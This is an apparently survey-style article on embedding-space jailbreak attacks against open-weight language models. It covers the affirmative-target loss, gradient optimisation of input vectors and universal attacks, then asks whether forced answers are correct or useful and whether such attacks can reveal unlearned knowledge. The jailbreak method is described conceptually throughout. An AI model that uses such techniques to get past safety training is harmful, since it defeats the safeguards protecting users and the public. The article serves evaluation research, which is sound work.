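# Accuracy and Usefulness of Harmful Content Elicited by Embedding-Space Attacks

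## How an embedding-space attack forces an answer, and what counts as success

An embedding-space attack is a way to make a language model answer a request that it would normally refuse. The attacker leaves the words of the request unchanged, adds extra numerical inputs beside them, and adjusts those numbers until the model begins its reply by agreeing. The method works on open-weight models, whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Researchers use it to test safety training and to look for knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. Reported success rates are very high. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) reached 100% on a standard set of harmful requests for every model they attacked. In such figures, a request counts as a success if a grader labels an answer to it as harmful. Far fewer people have measured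 whether the answers are true or useful to the attacker.

### Tokens, embeddings and the next token

A language model computes with numbers, so text has to become numbers first. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) divides the processing into three steps. First, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, typically a word or part of a word. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of *d* numbers, so a request of *n* tokens becomes a *d* × *n* grid. Finally, the layers of the network process this grid and produce the output.

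That output gives every token in the list a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place.

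In these terms, refusal is a high probability on openings such as "I cannot". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that whether a model gives harmful output depends heavily on those first few tokens. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 (an open-weight model from Meta) began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases. When the researchers made each of its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1%, because a refusal is what usually follows such words in ordinary text. Conversely, when they wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer into the replies of safety-trained models, the harmful share rose from near zero to over 50%.

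### The objective

So an attacker who controls the opening of a reply has most of what is needed to get past the refusal. The attack aims at exactly that. It looks for the extra vectors that make an agreeable opening, the affirmative target, as probable as possible:

$$\min_{e_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathcal{L} \;=\; -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_{\theta}\!\left(y_j \mid e,\; e_{\text{adv}},\; y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}\right)$$

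Here *e* stands for the embeddings of the request, and *e*<sub>adv</sub> for the free vectors, which are the only thing the attacker changes. The target is the *m* tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>m</sub>, for instance "Sure, the answer is". θ stands for the model's frozen weights, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model assigns to a target token given everything before it. The sum, called the cross-entropy loss, is small when the model assigns the target a high probability. The loss is about 6.9 if the whole target has a probability of 0.001, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.

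*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already used this loss for an attack made of text. Its search could only swap one token for another from the model's list, which is slow because there are no intermediate values between tokens. An embedding-space attacker can move vectors by any amount in any direction, and so can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and step the opposite way. The resulting vectors don't correspond to any word. Schwinn and colleagues also put no limit on how far the vectors may move, because they wanted to see the model's worst-case behaviour. An earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023), reported that triggering the target took fewer than nine passes, on average,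 through the chat version of Llama 2.

### Who can run the attack, and its variants

Someone who uses a model through a company's website or programming interface can usually send only text. This prevents the attack because they cannot insert raw vectors, and without the weights they cannot compute a gradient. An attacker also cannot fit the vectors on an open model and use them on a closed one, since each model has its own embedding table. Schwinn and colleagues found that the vectors no longer work as an attack once they are rounded to the nearest real tokens. Dubey and colleagues perturb the vectors at random instead of using gradients, but they still need to write into the embedding layer.

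The attacker in this threat model has downloaded the weights and runs the model on their own hardware, with no company filter on the output. They could also retrain the model to stop refusing. Schwinn and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2 and found that the attack needed less computation for the same success rate, so its appeal is partly convenience.

An individual attack fits a new set of vectors to each request. A universal attack fits one set to many requests at once by minimising their average loss, and the attacker can then reuse it on requests not used in the fitting. The difference matters for learning about the model, because vectors fitted to a single question, with a target that already contained the answer, could make a model output that answer even if it had never learned it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations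 of LLM Capabilities*, therefore used only universal attacks, so that success would reflect a capability in the model rather than an answer forced on it. As another safeguard, Schwinn and colleagues used targets in their tests of factual recall that contained an agreement to answer but not the answer itself.

Each layer of the network turns the vectors it receives into new ones, called hidden states, and passes them on. A hidden-state attack changes these intermediate vectors, whereas an embedding-space attack changes only what enters the first layer. The literature does not distinguish the two terms very well. Che and colleagues group embedding and hidden-state perturbations under "latent space", separate from attacks made of text and attacks that retrain the weights. The "multi-layer attack" in *Soft Prompt Threats* is an embedding-space attack because the free vectors enter at the input,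 although the researchers read text out of the intermediate layers. A result about damage to answers from one kind of attack need not hold for the other, because a hidden-state attack acts on a request that the model has already partly processed.

### What the loss leaves out

The sum in the formula stops at *m*, the last token of the target, so nothing the model produces after that point enters the loss. Suppose the model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 7 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 30. The right answer is 54. Two sets of vectors each give the opening "Sure, the answer is" a probability of 0.9, but the model continues with "54" under the first set and "64" under the second. The loss is about 0.1 for both, so the attacker's procedure does not favor the first set.

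Zou and colleagues acknowledged that, in their design, the rest of the reply is ["left unspecified in the attack objective"](#), and they had reasons for this choice.

The opening of an answer can serve as the target for almost any request, while a full answer would fit only one request and single out one of many acceptable wordings. The researchers also expected that a model pushed into agreeing would continue in the same "mode", and in their experiments it often did.

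The continuation is the model's own in the sense that no one optimised it, but the model may not be writing it under normal conditions. The free vectors stay in the input while the model generates every later token, so they can keep affecting the text long after the opening they were fitted to produce. The size of this effect has to be measured because it can't be determined from the formula.

There is some evidence that a model can give the forced opening and still not produce a useful answer. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) point out in *AdvPrefix* that the probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that start with it, including poor ones. They attacked four models with optimised text and labelled 800 responses by hand. As the loss fell, refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful replies (off topic, sarcastic or unrealistic) took their place, and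 more than 80% of attempts still failed. Failures remained common even when they wrote the target directly into the reply, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, so a better optimiser would not have fixed the problem. However, these were text attacks, and the grading covered whether a reply was complete and realistic, not whether its facts were correct.

Two other papers, each promoting a rival method, make similar criticisms. *ECHO* (2026) calls the affirmative opening a "compliance proxy" that produces agreeable first words without steering the body of the answer. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) reports embedding attacks whose output drifted from the meaning of the request.

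With newer safety training, the opening of a reply may be a less reliable sign of whether the model will go on to answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at each position in a reply. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with the paper's own method. A model trained this way can agree at the start and still refuse later.

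### Compliance, coherence, correctness, usefulness

"The attack succeeded" can therefore mean several things. The baker's question helps to separate them. Imagine a model whose developers have trained it to refuse arithmetic, and four replies it might give under attack:

| Reply | Compliance | Coherence | Correctness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with arithmetic." | no | yes | no answer to check | no |
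| "Sure, the answer is the answer is the answer is" | in form only | no | no answer to check | no |
| "Sure, the answer is 64. Seven trays of 12 make 94, less 30." | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Sure, the answer is 54. Seven trays of 12 make 84, less 30." | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Compliance means that the model answers instead of refusing. Coherence means that the text is readable and on topic, correctness that its claims are true, and usefulness that a person could act on it. The third reply is a problem because a grader who could not do the sum would rate it as highly as the fourth. Correctness and usefulness are nearly the same in such a short example, but a longer set of instructions may contain only true statements and still be useless because it omits an essential step.

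Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the arithmetic-refusing model for *The Jailbreak Tax* by training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse mathematics. It then refused 95.5% of a set of school word problems. They chose harmless questions because answers to harmful ones are hard to mark. Judging whether dangerous instructions would work takes an expert, and without a version of the model that does not refuse, no one can tell whether a bad answer comes from the attack or from the model's lack of knowledge. School mathematics gave the researchers both an answer key and a baseline, so they could report separately how often a jailbreak got any answer and how often that answer was right. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) reuses their model and also reports the two measures separately. However, none of the eight jailbreaks in *The Jailbreak Tax* was an embedding-space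 attack.

Papers on harmful requests seldom make this distinction so clearly. The meaning of "utility" also varies between papers. Nikolić and colleagues use it to mean a correct answer, while *Soft Prompt Threats* uses it to mean that the text is meaningful and of good quality, which the researchers assessed through perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is. Dubey and colleagues sort outputs into safe, unsafe and degenerate. They label a reply "unsafe" if it contains all or part of the requested harmful material, even if it only repeats one harmful phrase in a loop. They put hallucinated replies under "degenerate", along with off-topic text, but their definition of "unsafe" doesn't require the harmful material to be accurate.

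### What Schwinn and colleagues did not test

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they "did not evaluate if the affirmative response objective leads to more model hallucinations." They add that this omission is common in the field. Researchers generally count an attack as successful if the model responds coherently to the query, and do not check whether the response is correct. The published version of the paper, unlike the preprint, warns that this can lead to inaccurate assessments.

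In their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues report that some replies departed from the target and repeated the same phrase. They expected small changes to the method to fix this. Repetition is easy to spot, but a fluent reply with a wrong fact in it has no such obvious sign of error.

In its experiments on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, *Soft Prompt Threats* uses questions with known answers. The researchers checked the output for the right answer, so these tests come much closer to measuring correctness than the harmful requests do. But they counted a question as a success if the right answer appeared at least once over many attempts, regardless of how many other attempts gave wrong answers. If one reply in twenty gives the baker the correct total of 54 rolls, the question counts as a success. A baker who did not already know the total could pick out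 that reply only if 54 also came up more often than any other number, and the score does not record whether it did.

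## The view that a forced answer shows what the model knows

A model can hold a fact in its weights and still not state it when asked. Schwinn and colleagues see the embedding-space attack as a way to find such facts, and call it an "interrogation" tool for models that have gone through unlearning. Developers usually test unlearning by asking about the removed subject, and the model passes if it refuses or makes something up. If an attack then gets the right answer from the same weights, the training has only hidden the knowledge.

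### The interrogation argument

The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas retraining a model until it answers correctly might teach it the answer. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 wrote 55 questions, each with an affirmative opening for the reply that did not reveal the answer, and the researchers checked them by hand. They counted a reply as correct if it contained a keyword chosen in advance, and they did not use the keywords to fit the vectors.

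The remaining explanation is luck, but some answers are very hard to guess. When asked for the name of Hagrid's giant spider, the unlearned model answered "Sprinkles". Under attack, it produced rambling text and then the correct name, Aragog. Neither the question nor the target contained that name, and a model not trained on text about the spider would be unlikely to produce it. On this view, the name must therefore have come from the weights.

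### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

A correct answer is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but a wrong answer or a refusal is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a model that knows a fact states it under attack 30% of the time, and a model that doesn't know it states it 1% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, a correct answer raises the probability that the model knows the fact to 97%. A failure lowers it only to 41%, because even a model that knows the fact fails 70% of the time.

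A model may fail to state information it holds because the attack is poor. On the Harry Potter questions, Schwinn and colleagues got fewer correct answers when they used more free vectors, which they attributed to the vectors fitting the target too closely (overfitting). The wording of the question can matter just as much. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words, on about 34,000 simple facts. BERT got 31.1% right with hand-written prompts and 48.6% with input vectors optimised for each type of fact, using the same weights. If the whole gain was recall, which Zhong and colleagues went on to doubt, the hand-written prompts had missed more than a third of what the model could supply. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) adds that a model can pass tests on its output while traces of the removed data remain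 recoverable from its internal representations.

A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model knows something when the answer is easier to guess. *Nullify* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, uses text prompts to compare a model that had learned a set of facts with one retrained without them. Under one family of prompts, called prefix injection, the first model's output contained the right answer in 63.3% of cases and the second's in 8.7%, so the model that had learned the facts was about seven times as likely to give the right answer. With fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts, the rates were 28.5% and 21.0%, so a correct answer was hardly any evidence of knowledge.

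### One leak in many attempts

Schwinn and colleagues also argue that tests of unlearning should look at the worst case. Most evaluations had put each question to the model once. But if the information is sensitive, such as personal data a developer has promised to delete, the model should not reveal it even after repeated attempts, and an attacker who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as they like. The researchers cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that the security of a system should not depend on obscurity. They therefore use a cumulative success rate, which needs only one correct reply per question.

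*REBEL* (2026), which searches for text prompts that recover unlearned facts, sets a similar standard but adds the word "reliably". If unlearning has really removed the knowledge, no prompt should reliably bring it out. The word is needed because repeated attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. A model with a 1% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt would have an 18% chance of getting it at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a 63% chance in 100. The main text of *Soft Prompt Threats* gives the number of attempts as 20, while its appendix describes checking the output at each of 100 steps in the unlearning tests. Successive steps of one optimisation tend to produce similar replies, so the real chance of a lucky guess should be lower than these figures.

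Taking the best of 20 attempts multiplies the chance of a lucky correct answer by at most 20. The chance of guessing a name like Aragog remains tiny, so a correct answer under this worst-case measure can still support the claim that the model knows the name. The measure can't support that claim for a yes-or-no question, because almost any model would answer correctly at least once in 20 attempts.

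### Whether the vectors could carry the answer themselves

The chief objection is that the attack itself may supply the answer. Freezing the weights stops the attack from adding the answer to the model, but the optimised vectors are part of the input, and an input can contain an answer. Anyone can make a model write "Aragog" by typing the name into the prompt, where a reader can see it. Optimised vectors correspond to no words, so a reader couldn't tell whether they contained the name.

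The optimized vectors have room to hold the answer themselves. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each input vector consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector holds 65,536 bits. An attacker limited to text picks each token from a list of 32,000, which takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so a 100-token prompt holds about 1,500 bits. One optimized vector can therefore hold more than 40 times as much as the whole prompt.

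Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, considered even 1,500 bits too much information for an evaluation to add. They examined an earlier text attack that had raised an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55% on just under 1,300 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A choice among four options takes 2 bits, so they estimated the information in the correct answers at 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The attack's 100-token prompt could in principle have contained all of those answers. They therefore recommend that an evaluation add as little information as possible, which they call "minimal information injection".

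The researchers also tried to show the effect directly. They overfitted a copy of a small Llama model to the test questions, then used this copy and seven of the questions to optimise a text prefix. When they put the prefix in front of the questions, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix added knowledge. It may have, but accuracy would also rise if the prefix simply made the model better at handling multiple-choice questions.

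The clearest evidence on what a vector can carry comes from research on compression. For one vector, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the upper bound

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

where *L* is the number of tokens that the model can generate from the vector, *d* the number of entries in it, *b* the bits per entry and |*V*| the number of tokens in the model's list. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which has a list of 128,256 tokens, this comes to about 3,860 tokens.

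The researchers tested how much of this a model can use by putting one free vector in front of a text, freezing the model and optimising the vector until the model predicted the text from it. The loss was the same as in an embedding-space attack, except that the target was the entire text. They counted a length as successful if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. Llama 3.1 reproduced up to 1,568 tokens, roughly the length of a long newspaper article. Smaller models reproduced fewer, with one 160-million-parameter model reaching 80 tokens. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and a 1-billion-parameter model reproduced 7,168 tokens with 16 vectors.

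The model didn't need to know the text beforehand to reproduce it. Kuratov and colleagues tested old books, which were probably in the training data, and fan fiction published after October 2024, which was too recent to be there. The longest text the model reproduced was 1,568 tokens for both. It still reproduced 792 tokens of random words, where knowledge of English is little help. The researchers also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about a text, and got about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. That is about 7% of the theoretical maximum of 65,536 bits, but far more than the vector would need to supply an answer itself, since a four-token name takes at most 68 bits.

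*Memory Tokens* (2025) describes the same kind of storage, with one trained embedding for each text the frozen model should reproduce. Inspecting the vectors would probably not reveal the texts they store. According to *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025), vectors trained for the same text from different starting points often end up far apart.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this capacity to challenge the interrogation argument directly in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They tested models on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, whose answers no model released earlier could have learned. They optimised vectors to produce each complete answer from models that had never seen TOFU, models trained on it, and models trained on it and then put through one of seven unlearning methods. If the attack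 detected knowledge, the models that had never seen TOFU should have needed the most vectors. But Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 vectors if it had never seen the answers, 2.95 if it had learned them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One vector was also enough to force a string of 150 random characters. Chen and colleagues conclude that such attacks can make a model produce any text, whether or not it was in the training data.

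### Capacity is not use

The usual reply is that a vector with room for an answer contains one only if something puts it there. Kuratov and colleagues and Chen and colleagues included the whole text in the loss. At every step, the optimiser adjusted the vectors to bring the model's predictions closer to that text, so information could clearly pass from the text into the vectors. In the interrogation of an unlearned model, the loss stops at "the answer is", so it does not steer the optimiser towards "Aragog" rather than "Sprinkles".

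This is a good reply to Chen and colleagues. They present their procedure as based on the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats*, but they changed the part that the interrogation argument depends on. Their experiment shows that an auditor who optimises for the complete answer will get it from any model, and so learns nothing, but it does not show that vectors fitted to an agreeable opening would extract facts about the invented authors from a model that was never trained on them. Chen and colleagues themselves discuss text attacks that force only the opening of a reply, and say it is unclear whether these would extract specific unlearned passages.

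*Progressive Cramming* (2026) repeats the compression experiment with a stricter method that extends the target one token at a time. It finds no dense encoding of the meaning, and attributes the high capacity to how easily a vector can steer the model through its attention mechanisms, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. This weakens the idea that the vector stores the answer, and so partly supports the view that a forced answer shows what the model knows. But a model that is so easy to steer may also be easy to steer into a confident wrong answer.

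### Four controls

Experiments can separate recall from imported answers, and researchers have used four main controls.

The simplest safeguard is to keep the answer out of the target, as Schwinn and colleagues did in their question tests. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) applies the same rule to attacks that retrain the model, requiring that the new training data not directly reveal the answers to the test questions. The rule fails for yes-or-no questions because an agreeable "Yes" in the target is already an answer. Even with a good target, the rule doesn't show what the model would have guessed.

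A second control is to fit one set of vectors to some questions and test it on others. Schwinn and colleagues did this too, and on the Harry Potter questions the attack kept most of its success. This control is weaker if the fitting uses real answers, because the vectors can learn patterns that also hold in the test answers. Zhong and colleagues fitted their vectors on 800 facts of each type, such as places of birth, and tested them on other facts of the same type. When the answer was a continent, for example, it was Antarctica in 72% of cases. A simple classifier based on word counts, with no language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right by learning such patterns from the fitting data.

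Feng and colleagues found a similar problem in TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on held-out questions, although learning about one invented author should not have helped it answer questions about another.

This is the reason for the third control, a model that never learned the facts. *Erased, but Not Gone* argues more generally that researchers should judge unlearning against a model retrained without the data. Zhong and colleagues used a version that takes less computation, giving BERT random weights so it contained no facts. Optimised vectors still drew some correct answers from it, mostly by making it give the most common answer every time.

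Zhong and colleagues then removed every fact that the word-count classifier or a BERT retrained from scratch could predict from the fitting data. On the 23,493 facts that remained, optimised vectors got 33.0% right and hand-written prompts got 24.3%. The gap was much larger on the removed facts, at 75.6% against 41.5%. So a good part of the apparent recall was learned from the fitting data, but some of it remained after this control. Zhong and colleagues caution that the remaining facts might also be predictable in ways their classifiers missed.

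The fourth control is a deliberately false target. An experimenter could fit vectors to "Sure, the capital of France is Lyon" and to the true sentence, then compare how many steps and vectors each takes. If the false sentence took no more of either, forcing the true one would not be evidence of knowledge. Chen and colleagues' random characters and Kuratov and colleagues' random words come close to this test, and both show that input vectors can make a model produce text far from anything it has learned. However, a random string is not a plausible false fact. If a model has learned the true answer, a false one might be harder to force in a way that nonsense is not, and the extra difficulty would itself be a measure of knowledge.

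The table lists the controls in the four studies that optimised input vectors.

| Study | Answer kept out of the target | Held-out questions or facts | Model that never learned the content | False or meaningless target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | yes, in the question tests | yes | no | no |
| Zhong and colleagues | only for the test facts | yes | yes, BERT with random weights | no |
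| Chen and colleagues | no | no | yes | random characters |
| Kuratov and colleagues | no | no | yes, for texts newer than the models | random words |

None of the four studies fitted vectors to an opening that contained no answers and then tried them on a model that had never learned the facts. That test would settle most of the dispute. Its absence matters little when the answer is a name like Aragog, but it matters more when the score gives credit for partial matches. On TOFU, Schwinn and colleagues measured how many words a reply shared with the correct answer, and the attack roughly doubled that score. Some of the increase could come from the model switching to full sentences about an author, with the usual words about books and awards, whether or not the facts were right. They could have measured this by running the same attack on the ordinary chat version of Llama 2, which had not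 been trained on TOFU's invented authors.

A second test in *Soft Prompt Threats* has the same gap. The researchers fitted one set of vectors to 527 sentence pairs from the first Harry Potter book, with the real second sentence as the target, and tested it on 100 other pairs. Word overlap with the book rose from 0.11 to 0.22, which they take as evidence that the attack extracts training data. But the fitting used hundreds of real sentences from the book, so the vectors could have picked up its style and character names from them, as Zhong and colleagues' vectors picked up Antarctica.

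## The view that many forced answers are empty or invented

Sceptics suspect that many replies to harmful requests have the style of a real answer but lack its facts. A model pushed out of a refusal still has to produce text, and its training data includes enough recipes and manuals for it to imitate their form on any subject. It can write a confident opening and a numbered list without special knowledge, but a grader that checks only whether the model agreed to help and whether the topic is harmful will count that reply as a success.

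### Answers with nothing in them

The phrase "empty jailbreak" comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to answer a request it would refuse, and an earlier paper had claimed 43% success against GPT-4 for one that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. That paper printed the first lines of a reply, which looked like the start of dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the request and read the full replies, they found advice to make a plan, collect materials, put the pieces together and test the result, which would apply equally well to building something harmless.

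The researchers then assembled 313 requests that the major models refuse, and built a grader that gives little credit for such replies. A language model decides whether a reply is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

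where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both scales.

Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, and only two averaged more than 0.5. The text attack by Zou and colleagues, which uses the same loss as an embedding-space attack, worked on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These averages mix refusals with poor answers, so a low average doesn't by itself show that the answers were empty. Each average also covers a single method applied to every request. When Souly and colleagues took the best jailbreak for each request, the average rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three models. An attacker willing to try dozens of methods would nearly always get a specific and convincing reply.

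### Answers that are specific and wrong

Neither rating measures truth. The baker's wrong total of 64 rolls, with the working shown, could get 5 on both scales, for a score of 1. The true answer "somewhere above fifty" would score 0.375 if it got 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness.

Souly and colleagues chose these two ratings from ten candidates because they best predicted the researchers' own scores for replies to 15 requests. The candidates included "useful" and "consistent", but not "correct". The grader must comment on any errors before it gives its ratings, so it can mark the reply down if it detects the bad arithmetic. Errors are harder to catch in subjects outside the grader's knowledge, because it had only the request and the reply to work from. The researchers told their human labellers to look up factual claims on the web.

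Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, treat the problem as hallucination, a term they use for more than false statements. Their benchmark, BabyBLUE, tests for four kinds of hallucination. In the hypothetical examples below, an attacker asks for a bread recipe from a model trained to refuse questions about baking.

| Kind of hallucination | Example | Main check |
|---|---|---|
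| Conflict with the request | The reply argues against baking. | For requests for abusive text, a classifier estimates how toxic the reply is. |
| Conflict with the context | The reply begins with flour and drifts into the history of wheat. | A program counts how many of the people and things named in the request's background material reappear in the reply. |
| Conflict with the facts | The reply sets the oven to 60 °C. | A language model without refusals compares the reply with an expert's reference answer. If the reply is code, a program runs it in isolation. |
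| Logical incoherence | The reply tells the reader to knead the dough eleven times in a row. | A formula combines perplexity with the similarity of neighbouring sentences and the way their subjects and objects carry over. |

Replies go through these checks only after a general classifier labels them harmful and a second model, reasoning step by step, agrees. If no expert has written a reference answer, the fact check relies on the checking model's own knowledge, so it can't be more reliable than that.

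Mei and colleagues compared three ways of grading the same replies. The most lenient, from an older benchmark called AdvBench, counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase. The second is the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, and BabyBLUE is the third. These are the average success rates of seven text attacks on 100 requests:

| Model | No refusal phrase | HarmBench classifier | BabyBLUE |
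|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 43% | 26% | 10% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 41% | 22% | 10% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 75% | 54% | 25% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 77% | 52% | 28% |

BabyBLUE rejected roughly half or more of the replies that the HarmBench classifier had counted as successes, and human experts mostly supported the stricter labels in a review. The drop is probably larger than it would be on ordinary requests, because Mei and colleagues wrote or adapted these 100 requests for subjects where invented details are hard to spot. The rates also don't show how many of the rejected replies were false, since a reply could fail for being repetitive or going off topic.

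### Grading against a reference

A later study, *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to separating empty answers from false ones. It sorts replies into five groups: refusals, irrelevant replies, replies too vague to help, incorrect replies and successes. Along with the request and the reply, its grader, FJAR, receives a list of topic keywords and the points a full answer has to cover, so it can check the reply against that list instead of judging by tone.

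The researchers ran five text attacks on four models, with 200 requests each, and five graduate students judged the results. Averaged over the 20 pairings of attack and model, the students counted 11% of attempts as successes. A common grader based on GPT-4 counted 39%, the StrongREJECT grader 21% and FJAR 10%. Without the reference, FJAR's own figure went up to 19%, so most of its strictness came from having something to compare the reply with. (For one of the attacks, the published results give identical figures for two different models under six of the graders, which may be a copying error. The averages barely change if that attack is left out.)

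Vague replies were the most common problem among the failed answers, while incorrect ones were rare for every attack and model. This breakdown counts against the view that forced answers are mostly invented, and suggests that the bad ones are much more often empty than false.

But the method probably undercounts false answers. FJAR checks for refusal, relevance, helpfulness and correctness in that order and stops at the first failure, so a vague reply that also contains a false claim is counted only as vague. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the references, so a reply that repeats one of that model's mistakes could pass as correct. Liu and colleagues attribute the incorrect answers to the models' limits and say the attacks had little effect on them, but they didn't test this by putting the same questions to a model that answers without an attack.

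### Whether the model had the knowledge to give

A model can't give a correct answer it never learned. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, find it odd that jailbroken models appear able to answer almost any question about crime. Developers don't deliberately train models on reliable criminal expertise, and the material on crime in the training data is often fragmentary, outdated or wrong. The researchers therefore tested the models' knowledge directly, without jailbreaks. They wrote about 20,000 questions on drugs, weapons and financial fraud, based on manuals and underground forums, and put them to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

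| Test | Range over the four models | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Open question: share of the expected keywords in the reply | 17–28% | close to 0% |
| Multiple choice with four options: right in all three orderings of the options | 41–62% | 1.6% |
| True or false | 62–67% | about 50% |

The models clearly contained some knowledge, but much less than a success rate near 100% would suggest. The true-or-false results are the strongest evidence against treating the models as reliable experts, because a model that can tell a real procedure from an altered one only two times in three is likely to make similar mistakes in its own instructions.

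The results on the open-ended questions are harder to interpret because a correct reply in other words would miss the keywords. So would a refusal, and safety-trained models could plausibly refuse questions about weapons without a jailbreak. The smallest model's answers also contained about as many of the keywords as GPT-4o's, roughly 24% each under the basic settings, which would be surprising if the test measured only knowledge.

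Yan and colleagues also found that accuracy rises to 82–84% if a question counts as correct when the model gets it right in at least one of the three orderings. They take this as a sign of considerable hidden knowledge, but guessing would produce most of the increase. A model that knew 54% of the answers and guessed the rest independently each time would be right in all three orderings on 55% of questions, and at least once on 81%.

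The same models did well at planning. On 150 harmless tasks designed to share the structure of harmful ones, they scored 0.84 to 0.86 out of 1 for completeness, as graded by another language model. Good planning combined with patchy knowledge would produce a well-organised answer with wrong or missing details. Many graders would not catch these flaws. Yan and colleagues took answers containing real criminal knowledge and replaced all of that knowledge with false material, but kept the malicious tone. Under each of five published sets of grading instructions, GPT-4o still labelled between 60% and 100% of the altered answers as successful jailbreaks.

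### Missing knowledge and damage from the attack

A forced answer may be bad either because the model doesn't know the correct answer, or because it knows the answer but the attack has disrupted how it processes the request. In the first case, a better attack on the same model can't supply the missing knowledge, but the same attack on a more knowledgeable model might get a correct answer. In the second, a gentler attack could recover the answer from the same model.

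Separating these explanations takes a baseline: a version of the model that answers the same questions without refusing and without being attacked. Let *b* be the share of questions that this version gets right, and *a* the share that the refusing version gets right when an attack makes it answer. Then

$$1-a = (1-b) + (b-a)$$

Suppose the baseline gets 60 questions in 100 right and the attacked model 45. Of the 55 points of error, 40 were there before anyone attacked the model, and the attack added 15. (The 15 is a net figure, since an attack could also turn some wrong answers into right ones.)

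Of the four studies, only Souly and colleagues used a proper baseline, which they did in two ways. First, they gave all 313 requests, rewritten by each jailbreak, to Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B whose developers had trained away its refusals. Dolphin answers such requests without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak can change the quality of its answers but not its willingness to give them. The jailbreaks that most often got the safety-trained models to answer tended to lower Dolphin's scores. Those scores rate how specific and convincing an answer is, so the drop shows a loss of detail and plausibility more directly than a loss of truth.

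Their second test measured whether answers were true, by applying the jailbreaks to 171 questions that GPT-4o has no reason to refuse, taken from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Again, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce accuracy the most. An earlier version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that GPT-4's score fell from 78% to as low as 35% under some jailbreaks, even after the researchers excluded replies that didn't choose one of the options. Guessing would give 25%. Missing knowledge can't explain this drop, because GPT-4 got most of the questions right without a jailbreak.

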